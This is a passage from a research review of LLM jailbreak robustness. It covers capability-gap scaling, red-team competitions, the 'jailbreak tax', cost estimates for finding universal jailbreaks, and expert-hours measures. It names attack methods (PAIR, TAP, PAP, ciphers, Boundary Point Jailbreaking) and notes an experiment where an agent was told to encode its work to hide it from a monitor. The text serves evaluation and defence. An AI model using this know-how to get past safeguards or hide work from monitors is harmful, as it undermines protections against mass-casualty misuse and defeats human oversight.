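In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack other language models. The 22 attackers were open-weight models, and the 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Safety-trained models often refuse to write jailbreaks, so the researchers first trained the attackers a little further to remove their refusals. This changed the attackers' scores by at most four percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam that the researchers used to measure capability.

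Each attacker used four methods. PAIR rewrites a request repeatedly in response to feedback, TAP explores several rewrites in parallel and drops the weak ones, PAP uses persuasion techniques, and Crescendo is the small-steps approach described earlier. The attack success rate was the share of 50 harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the best result among the four methods.

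More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rose almost linearly with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success was most closely related to scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less closely to scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers draw on persuasion and an understanding of people. However, strong models score well in nearly every subject, so the difference between subjects is only weak evidence for this.

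More capable models were also harder to jailbreak. The highest success rate of any attacker fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and quickly once the target scored higher.

For a single target, Panfilov and colleagues predict success from the gap between the two scores. They first convert each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The gap δ is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the predicted success rate is

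attack success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(kδ + b)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The slope k sets how strongly the gap affects the success rate, and b shifts the curve according to how well protected the target is. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on about 31% of requests.

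If a target scores 80%, an attacker that scores 30% would succeed on about 1% of requests, one that scores 60% on about 8%, and one that scores 80% on 31%. The release of a better open-weight model can therefore make a deployed model easier to jailbreak, even if the deployed model hasn't changed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems after each such release.

The straight line for attackers is compatible with the sigmoid for individual targets, because each target's curve is steep at a different point and averaging many such curves can produce a nearly straight line.

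The researchers also fitted a curve only to Qwen2.5 models, which are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on the closed reasoning models, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study. The curve closely matched the results. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond small open models, at least for these four attacks.

### The forecast for human attackers

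Panfilov and colleagues use the same curve to forecast how well people will do against future models. They treat a human attacker as someone who would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and keep that score fixed while the targets improve. The median curve then gives these rates:

| Target's exam score | Gap δ | Forecast success rate for a human |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | 0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
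| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

If this is right, people will find it much harder to write jailbreaks by hand once models clearly outscore them. But the forecast depends on several assumptions that may not hold.

The first assumption is that an exam score measures a person's skill at jailbreaking. Exam scores are a reasonable stand-in for this skill when comparing language models, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. People's abilities are more uneven, and a talented jailbreaker might do badly on university chemistry questions. People also apply what they learn from one success to the next request, whereas the study ran each attack separately for each request. The curve may therefore underestimate skilled people.

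Panfilov and colleagues also found that stronger attack methods let an attacker succeed across a larger capability gap. TAP was generally the most successful of the four methods when the attacker was far behind its target. A future method could do the same, as could a model trained specifically to write jailbreaks, since its exam score would understate its skill at jailbreaking. So far, though, such models have often done poorly against newer targets.

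Real attackers can also get help from AI. Someone who uses a strong open-weight model to write jailbreaks has the model's abilities as well as their own, and the model's abilities will keep improving with new releases. If attackers' best tools improve as fast as the targets, the capability gap and the predicted success rate stay the same. The table's forecast applies only to unaided people, who may be a shrinking share of serious attackers.

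The exam is also imprecise near the top of its scale. Raising the score from 95% to 98% cuts the forecast from 11% to 2%, but that increase could reflect a few ambiguous questions rather than a real difference in resistance.

A more basic problem, noted earlier, is that developers tend to do more to protect their more capable models. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on safety training, so the study could not separate the effect of capability from the effect of developers' safety work. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack much better than their exam scores would predict, probably because of how Meta trained them to refuse. The researchers excluded these four when fitting the overall trend for targets, which then explained 83% of the variation. Later Llama models followed the general pattern. Developers can evidently make a weak model hard to jailbreak, so the trend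 reflects typical developer practice more than a fixed effect of capability.

### What competitions show

Contests in which people try to jailbreak frontier models show a weaker link between capability and robustness. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, plotted results from a competition run with Gray Swan against scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust. The talk's written summary gives an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

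Davies contrasts this with two models released six months apart, the later of which took his team roughly 40 times as long to jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also cites this figure. Davies attributes the rise to investment in classifiers and extra training, but comparing two models can't establish that this was the cause, since they may have differed in many ways. A comparison within a single model is more convincing. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak the model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so the difference most likely came from the developer's work on biological safeguards.

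Gray Swan and the Institute have published results from two large competitions in attacking AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents, to break the rules they had been given. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then tried successful attacks from one model on others and compared the results with the models' GPQA scores, a measure of capability. More capable models resisted attacks better on average, but there were large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5, which the organisers describe as ten times larger than GPT-4o and clearly more capable, was not correspondingly harder to break.

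*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with GPQA score was −0.31, so stronger models were slightly harder to attack. The relationship in Davies's chart is almost exactly as strong, but the two may share data, so they may not be separate confirmations.

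With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.31 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which includes both a strong protective effect and a small harmful one. The contest therefore doesn't rule out an effect of capability, but it does show that capability is a poor guide to how well a particular model will resist attacks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi.

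The pattern is clearer among models from the same developer, where more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Amazon's more capable Nova model also did better than its weaker one. Models from one company probably receive similar safety training, so these comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of capability. But they cover very few models, and a company may still put more work into protecting its most capable one.

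Both competitions are imperfect evidence about jailbreaks. The later contest included only prompt injections. The 2025 contest included both prompt injections and direct attacks by the user, and the prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the direct attacks.

These results are compatible with the steep curve that Panfilov and colleagues found. Their targets ranged from small models that scored about 20% on their exam to leading reasoning models, while the contests mostly compared strong models with one another. A trend that is obvious across a wide range of capability can almost disappear within a narrow range. Panfilov and colleagues also set aside the four models that departed most from their trend. Those exceptions fit Davies's view that a developer's effort can outweigh capability.

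The competition results are probably the better guide to the risk from a particular frontier model, because the choice is usually between strong models. A new model that scores well on exams is not necessarily robust. The capability-gap curve is more useful for predicting what happens to an existing model as attackers' tools improve.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

An attack counts as successful in most of these studies if a judge decides that the answer is harmful. That doesn't mean the answer is correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested correctness by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school maths problems, and then jailbreaking them. It defines the tax as

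jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after a successful jailbreak) / baseline accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and answers 60% correctly when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. Only successful jailbreaks count, so refusals don't lower the 60% figure.

The study tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tax was close to zero for some attacks, including one that fills the conversation with examples of compliance, but above 90% for some that use another model to rewrite the question. The rewriting can change a question so much that the model answers a different one. PAIR and TAP, two of the four methods in the capability-gap study, were among the attacks with the highest tax, so some of the successes counted in that study may have been nearly useless to an attacker.

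*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* provides the evidence that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve. Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. Nineteen of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher, and the rest use methods such as role-play or specially optimised text. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards.

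The researchers tried ten ways of prompting for each combination of jailbreak and question set, such as asking the model to decode the text before answering, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak, so the comparison is fair. They also ran the strongest model, Opus 4.6, with and without maximum thinking effort, a setting that lets it reason at length before it answers. Averaged over the five question sets, the scores were:

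| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Mean accuracy with a jailbreak | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

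The relative loss is the average of the losses on the five question sets, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the two accuracy columns.

The strongest configuration's lead over Haiku 4.5 was 22 points without a jailbreak and 36 points with one. Switching to a more capable model therefore improves scores more for someone using a jailbreak than for an ordinary user, at least on these questions. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking also scored higher on every question set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

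Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. Opus 4.5 could read some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly. For jailbreaks that don't use ciphers, most of the performance loss had already disappeared by Sonnet 4. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more, probably because the model has more to work through before it reaches the question.

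The loss varies by task. Jailbreaks lowered the score of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking from 97.0% to 73.2% on a test of multi-step DNA cloning problems, a relative loss of about a quarter, but the model lost nothing on a test about laboratory protocols. Across all the models, the loss was largest on the questions that needed the most reasoning. The average relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts about biology. With only five question sets, though, something other than reasoning could explain the difference.

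Jailbreaks may reduce agents' performance much more. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers applied nine jailbreaks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as it carried out biology research tasks with tools. The model lost 40% of its performance on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the ordinary questions. For the cipher attacks, they told the agent to encode its work so that a monitor couldn't read it directly, but it often slipped back into plain text. A better attack might preserve more of the agent's ability, but a real monitor would probably have caught many of these attempts.

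An average over 28 jailbreaks may also matter less than the best one, since an attacker can choose. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Some complex ciphers got past them fairly often but reduced the model's performance by about a third. The exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text the classifiers fail to flag. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers on the three protected models, and its average performance loss on the science questions was below 5%. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the loss was about 2%. Making the attack better at evading the classifier didn't increase the loss, so a developer can't rely on better evasion making the model less capable.

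The study covers only one family of models, although the researchers expect the general trend to hold for others. They tested harmless questions and assumed that a jailbreak would reduce performance on dangerous requests by a similar amount. Answering multiple-choice questions is also easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, where a novice may not notice a small error that can ruin the result.

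The new study also revises the earlier finding less completely than one might conclude from its headline numbers. All 28 of its jailbreaks use fixed templates, and none has another model rewrite the question. The attacks with a tax above 90% in *The Jailbreak Tax* all relied on such rewriting, so the new study doesn't show how much they would reduce a frontier model's performance. It does show that some effective jailbreaks now reduce performance very little, which makes the tax an unreliable defence against an attacker who can choose among methods.

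### Success over many steps

A jailbreak that unlocks most of a model's ability may still not be enough for a long task. The ten-step example given earlier uses a mathematical model from an appendix to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*. In that model, the chance of success at each step is 95% with full help from the AI, 50% when the AI gives about half the detail, and 5% with little or no help.

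The comparison between separate jailbreaks and a universal one extends to any number of steps, N. With an even chance of getting each separate jailbreak, the attacker's chance of completing any one step is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

and the chance of completing all of them is 0.5^N. With an even chance of finding one universal jailbreak, it is

0.5 × 0.95^N + 0.5 × 0.05^N

The number of steps makes a large difference to this comparison:

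| Steps | Unguarded AI | Separate jailbreak for each step | One universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 3% | 39% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 30% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.0001% | 18% |

Whether a jailbreak is universal makes no difference when the process has only one step. When the jailbreaks are independent, each extra step makes the safeguards look almost twice as effective. With a universal jailbreak, the safeguards roughly halve the attacker's chance of success, however long the process is. The very reassuring estimates for long processes therefore come almost entirely from assuming that jailbreaks are independent.

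Anthropic's calculation has the same feature. Based on its best red-teamer's performance, Anthropic assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail on each step and a 40% chance of getting half the detail. The chance of completing a step is then 77%. The chance of completing ten steps is about 7%, only eight times lower than with an unguarded model. For 50 steps, Anthropic reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, while multiplying the average chances gives about 36,000-fold. But if the same 60% chance applied once to the whole 50-step process, the attacker would succeed about 4.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% with an unguarded model, which is less than a twofold reduction.

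Realistic cases fall between these extremes. An attacker might have a small chance of finding a universal jailbreak and otherwise have to work step by step. If that chance is 1% and the attacker otherwise has an even chance at each step, the chance of completing all ten steps is about 0.7%. That is seven times the chance with separate jailbreaks alone, and the universal jailbreak accounts for about 86% of it. For a long process, reducing even a small chance of a universal jailbreak can therefore matter more than blocking a larger share of individual requests.

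The 60% figure also isn't really a chance that applies independently to each step. No red-teamer got fully detailed answers to more than six of Anthropic's ten test questions. If a technique works on only some questions, the attacker can find out which steps are missing and look for help elsewhere. Someone with full help on six steps and half the detail on the other four would complete a ten-step process about 5% of the time. If a textbook or an experienced friend could fully replace the AI on those four steps, the chance of completing the process would return to 60%.

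Retrying has a similar effect. In the example with separate jailbreaks, two independent tries at each step raise the total from 0.1% to about 6%, and three raise it to about 26%. This assumes that the attacker notices a failure and can repeat the step, but a novice working with scarce or dangerous materials often couldn't do this. Anthropic acknowledges that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking further questions. It also says that its inputs may exaggerate the danger, because the red-teamers received feedback on their answers and some high-scoring answers contained the right keywords without being useful instructions. These points could change the inputs considerably, but they don't justify treating the steps as independent.

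The jailbreak tax also matters more over many steps, so a loss that looks minor on a single question can still protect against a long process. Suppose an attacker would complete ten steps 60% of the time with no tax, and a universal jailbreak reduces the chance of success at each step by the same proportion as it reduces benchmark accuracy. The 2% loss from Boundary Point Jailbreaking on Opus 4.6 would lower the attacker's chance of completing all ten steps to 49%, the 7.7% average loss to 27%, and Haiku 4.5's 33.1% loss to about 1%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected. An attacker who can check the model's answers would lose much less.

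## Red-team tests of deployed models

Red-teaming a deployed model with its safeguards running measures robustness more directly than comparing exam scores, but testers don't agree on how to do it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work or compare them across models. Most published tests measure a success rate, the hours an expert needs, or the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

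### Three measures that can disagree

An attack success rate is easy to calculate from a large automated test. It measures how often a model fails, but not whether the failures give an attacker reliable help. Expert hours measure how long skilled red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak. This is closer to what a determined attacker would face, but it depends on the testers and which attacks they already know. A third measure is the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak by automated search. Other testers can repeat the search, but its cost rises with the developer's price per request, so a cheap model can look easier to jailbreak than an expensive one with equally good safeguards.

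The three measures can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A answers 10% of harmful requests under attack, but no single technique works on more than a fifth of the requests. Model B answers only 1% because almost every technique fails, but one rare technique works on every request. Model B has the lower attack success rate but is the only one with a universal jailbreak. An expert who already knows the technique would break model B in minutes, while finding it by random search might cost thousands of dollars.

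### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, compares four leading models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying prompts, because developers block prompts that circulate widely. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, and the other 44 support it, disguise it or follow up on the answer. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the team tested 1,500. It generated 1,000 of those at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

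The team tested attacks on 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals were technical requests with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

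An AI judge scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that this was because OpenAI trains its models to give safe partial answers, so a reply that starts out helpfully may contain nothing dangerous.

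| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had also exposed. Across the domains of the two weaker models, the success rates of the two approaches had a rank correlation of 0.93. Low-effort random testing can therefore show a developer where its model is weak, even if it badly underestimates the severity of those weaknesses.

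### What the prices mean

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the team's average spending per universal jailbreak found by its random search. It counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain, but the technical report doesn't support this, and the team found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. For cyber alone, the average for Grok 4.5 was $24. The overall average is higher because it includes spending in all five domains but counts a jailbreak that works in several only once.

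An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

In one hypothetical case, an attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the survivors on about 100. If one candidate in 50 is universal, 10% pass the first check, and each attempt costs 10 cents, the attacker would make an average of about 17.5 attempts per candidate and spend about $88 to find a universal jailbreak. Without the first check, the same search would cost about $515. The estimate also rises if the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

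On this basis, a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the first check would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The price of a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 is thus $24, $206 or $954, depending on how it is calculated. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the prices because it stayed the same under every assumption that Timm and colleagues tried. The prices also exclude the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts.

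The team had no successes to average for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used a statistical rule: if n independent trials all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, for example, an attacker should expect to need at least about 330 candidates to find one that works. Timm and colleagues' version of this calculation gives a minimum cost of about $14,200. They give the same minimum for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figure reflects the limits of the test more than the strength of any one model. The true cost of breaking Fable 5 could be slightly or far above this minimum.

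The test may also have overlooked some biology jailbreaks on the newer models, because the AI judge didn't catch every harmful answer. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judge had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the harmful biology answers for every attack, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the three-quarters threshold. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, because expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. In cyber the judge missed only 11%, so the clean results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are stronger evidence there.

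Grok and Gemini seem better protected in biology than in the other domains. Gleave suggested that developers started with biology and that safeguards take about a year to mature. He also thinks the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI also used these attacks to define the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is deliberately low. Developers can meet it with defences that their competitors have described publicly and already use, so a model that fails lacks protections that were available to its developer. There may still be other easy ways to break a model that passes.

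One reason is that the standard covers only static attacks, which the attacker prepares in advance. In a dynamic attack, a person or program uses each response to adjust the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left out dynamic attacks because testing so many attacks and goals this way would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that dynamic attacks can work on robust models when static ones don't. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, described earlier, is one such attack.

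A static test can therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, because an attacker who can use any method will do at least as well as one limited to static attacks, and may do far better. The $14,200 minimum applies to someone searching the way FAR.AI did, and a dynamic attack could cost less.

### Automated attacks on three Claude models

Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, did use dynamic attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the source of the 620 harmful Fable 5 answers cited earlier. The study covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, child safety, copyright and medical advice.

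Franco used four kinds of attack. Three of them, TAP, PAIR and PAP, also appeared in the capability-gap study. TAP and PAIR keep revising a request based on the target model's replies, while PAP rewrites it only once. The fourth kind applies fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play. An open-weight model without refusal training did the rewriting. Five AI judges from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

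| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| PAP | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| PAIR | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | No test |
| Fixed disguises | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | No test |
| Total | 1,315 of 66,954 (2.0%) | 620 of 66,374 (0.9%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.2%) |
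| TAP and PAP only | 902 of 15,652 (5.8%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.7%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.2%) |

An attempt here is one complete run of an attack on one request, so one TAP attempt can involve many prompts. The totals are not comparable across models because fixed disguises, which almost never worked, made up about 70% of the attempts on the two older models and none on Fable 5.1. In the last row, which is the fair comparison, Fable 5 failed about half as often as Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, failed three times as often as Fable 5.

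Robustness therefore seems to have fallen in a minor update, which customers might assume is at least as safe as the version it replaces. About two thirds of the extra failures came from PAP, the simplest of the rewriting attacks. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on psychological manipulation, where 46% of attempts succeeded. However, TAP's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. FAR.AI saw a similarly uneven change between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The universal biology jailbreaks disappeared, while the numbers in the other domains stayed about the same or rose. A developer that relies on the previous version's test results could therefore overestimate or underestimate the new version's robustness.

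The main weakness in the comparison is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both methods by about the same proportion, whereas PAP's rate rose about eighteenfold and TAP's by only three quarters. But an attacker that writes better prompts might help PAP more, because PAP gets only one try, while TAP can recover from a poor first attempt. The newer attacker can't easily explain the improvement on child safety, so the models probably differ. Franco regards the direction of the change as better established than its size. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but he had not done so.

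Fable 5 responded to only 56% of attempts in the fair comparison, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage under TAP came from not responding. For PAP, the large differences remained even among answered prompts. Unanswered prompts matter to customers whose legitimate requests are also affected, but an attacker who gets no answer has still failed, so the original rates, which count all attempts, are the better measure of misuse risk.

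Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models, however many of the five judges had to agree. The order of the other two was less certain. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when Franco required only one or two judges to agree.

### Reconciling the results for Fable 5

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, while Franco's automated attacks got 620 harmful answers from it. Both results can be right because Franco counted any single harmful answer as a success, while FAR.AI required one technique to work on three quarters of a domain. Franco's best attack succeeded on 5% of requests overall and about 10% in the worst category, far below FAR.AI's threshold.

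The studies also covered different subjects. Many of Fable 5's failures were on topics outside FAR.AI's five domains, such as misinformation, where TAP and PAP together succeeded 22% of the time. In cybersecurity, which both studies covered, those two attacks succeeded four times in about 1,450 attempts. The results for static attacks agree even more closely, since Franco's fixed disguises worked on 0.04% of attempts. Fable 5 therefore seems to have many narrow weaknesses in subjects that its developer protects less, but few in cybersecurity that low-effort attacks can find.

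A count of universal jailbreaks can miss differences in robustness between models. FAR.AI found none in either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, but in Franco's study, TAP and PAP together succeeded on 9.2% of cybersecurity attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5. That difference could matter a great deal to an attacker who needs help with only one step.

Neither study used dynamic attacks to search for a universal jailbreak, which would have been a harder test of Fable 5. Franco's rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because he did not model all the filters and monitoring in a commercial product.

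### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) searches for universal jailbreaks with whatever methods its experts can devise, and measures how long each one takes to find. It looks for jailbreaks that get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

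The time needed to jailbreak a system rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours, the fortyfold increase mentioned earlier. The team broke the first system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily. Progress also varied between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

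By 2026, according to Gleave, a determined expert needed weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The increase from minutes to hours to weeks suggests rapid improvement, but FAR.AI and AISI may have measured time or success differently, and Davies calls time a rough measure. Experts also learn from each model they break, so the time they need for the next one understates the difficulty for a newcomer.

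Anthropic's test of its first Constitutional Classifiers is the largest published effort, measured in hours. The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let participants see up to 128 more tokens (fragments of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

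If every hour of work had the same chance of success, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would put the rate below about one per 1,000 hours. AISI's experts broke a well-protected system in about seven hours. The two teams attacked different systems, but the gap also suggests that specialists achieve far more per hour than typical participants. A developer that reports only total hours could therefore make its safeguards look stronger by recruiting more inexperienced people.

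The prototype refused too many harmless requests for commercial use, so Anthropic trained a more practical classifier focused on chemical weapons. In automated tests that included new kinds of jailbreak, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But people later found a broad jailbreak. Anthropic began using such classifiers in its products with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested result from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

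Experts disagree about how far this progress can go. Gleave worked on the problem for a decade and expected attackers to keep the advantage, but he now believes that defenders can win when an attacker needs long, detailed help. The model must understand the harmful task and help with it for thousands of words, which gives monitors many chances to detect the misuse. He is less hopeful about cyberattacks, because much of the code an attacker wants resembles ordinary software. Davies said in December 2025 that the field was still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers, whose methods had improved each time the defences did.

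### Newer models

There is little independent evidence on how well models released since September 2026 resist jailbreaks. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 are the most detailed. OpenAI reports, based on its own tests and those of outside red-teamers, that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer exchanges. FAR.AI's July attacks couldn't confirm this improvement because GPT-5.6 Sol already withstood all of them, so ranking the best models would require harder attacks.

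Rankings from the security company F5 suggest that the order of models by security can change within months. In F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, much as on FAR.AI's leaderboard. In a table with newer models in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third and Fable 5.1 seventh. Fable's lower place is consistent with Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5, though a model can also drop in a ranking because its competitors improve. Grok 4.7's third place doesn't show that it would pass FAR.AI's test.

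Gray Swan's December 2026 figures, given earlier, also cover newer models, but they measure prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate, according to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site. That is reassuring for people who let it read untrusted web pages, but it doesn't show that Google has fixed the jailbreaks FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Do attackers just move to the weakest model?

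*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that everyone's security depends heavily on the least robust frontier model that attackers can access, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. If that is right, a developer that makes its own model robust protects people only from harm that less robust models couldn't help cause.

The formula for λ, the expected number of successful jailbreaks, shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that two robust models each have a λ of 0.01 per month, and two weaker ones have λs of 1 and 2. The total is 3.02, so the chance of at least one jailbreak in a month is 95.1%. Making both robust models unbreakable would lower that chance only to 95.0%.

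Fixing one weak model may not help much. If Grok 4.5 had been as robust as Fable 5 in July 2026, the lowest average price on the leaderboard would have been $278 instead of $58. Fixing Gemini 3.1 Pro as well would have raised that price above $14,000, but attackers could still have turned to open-weight models, none of which has taken FAR.AI more than a few hours to break.

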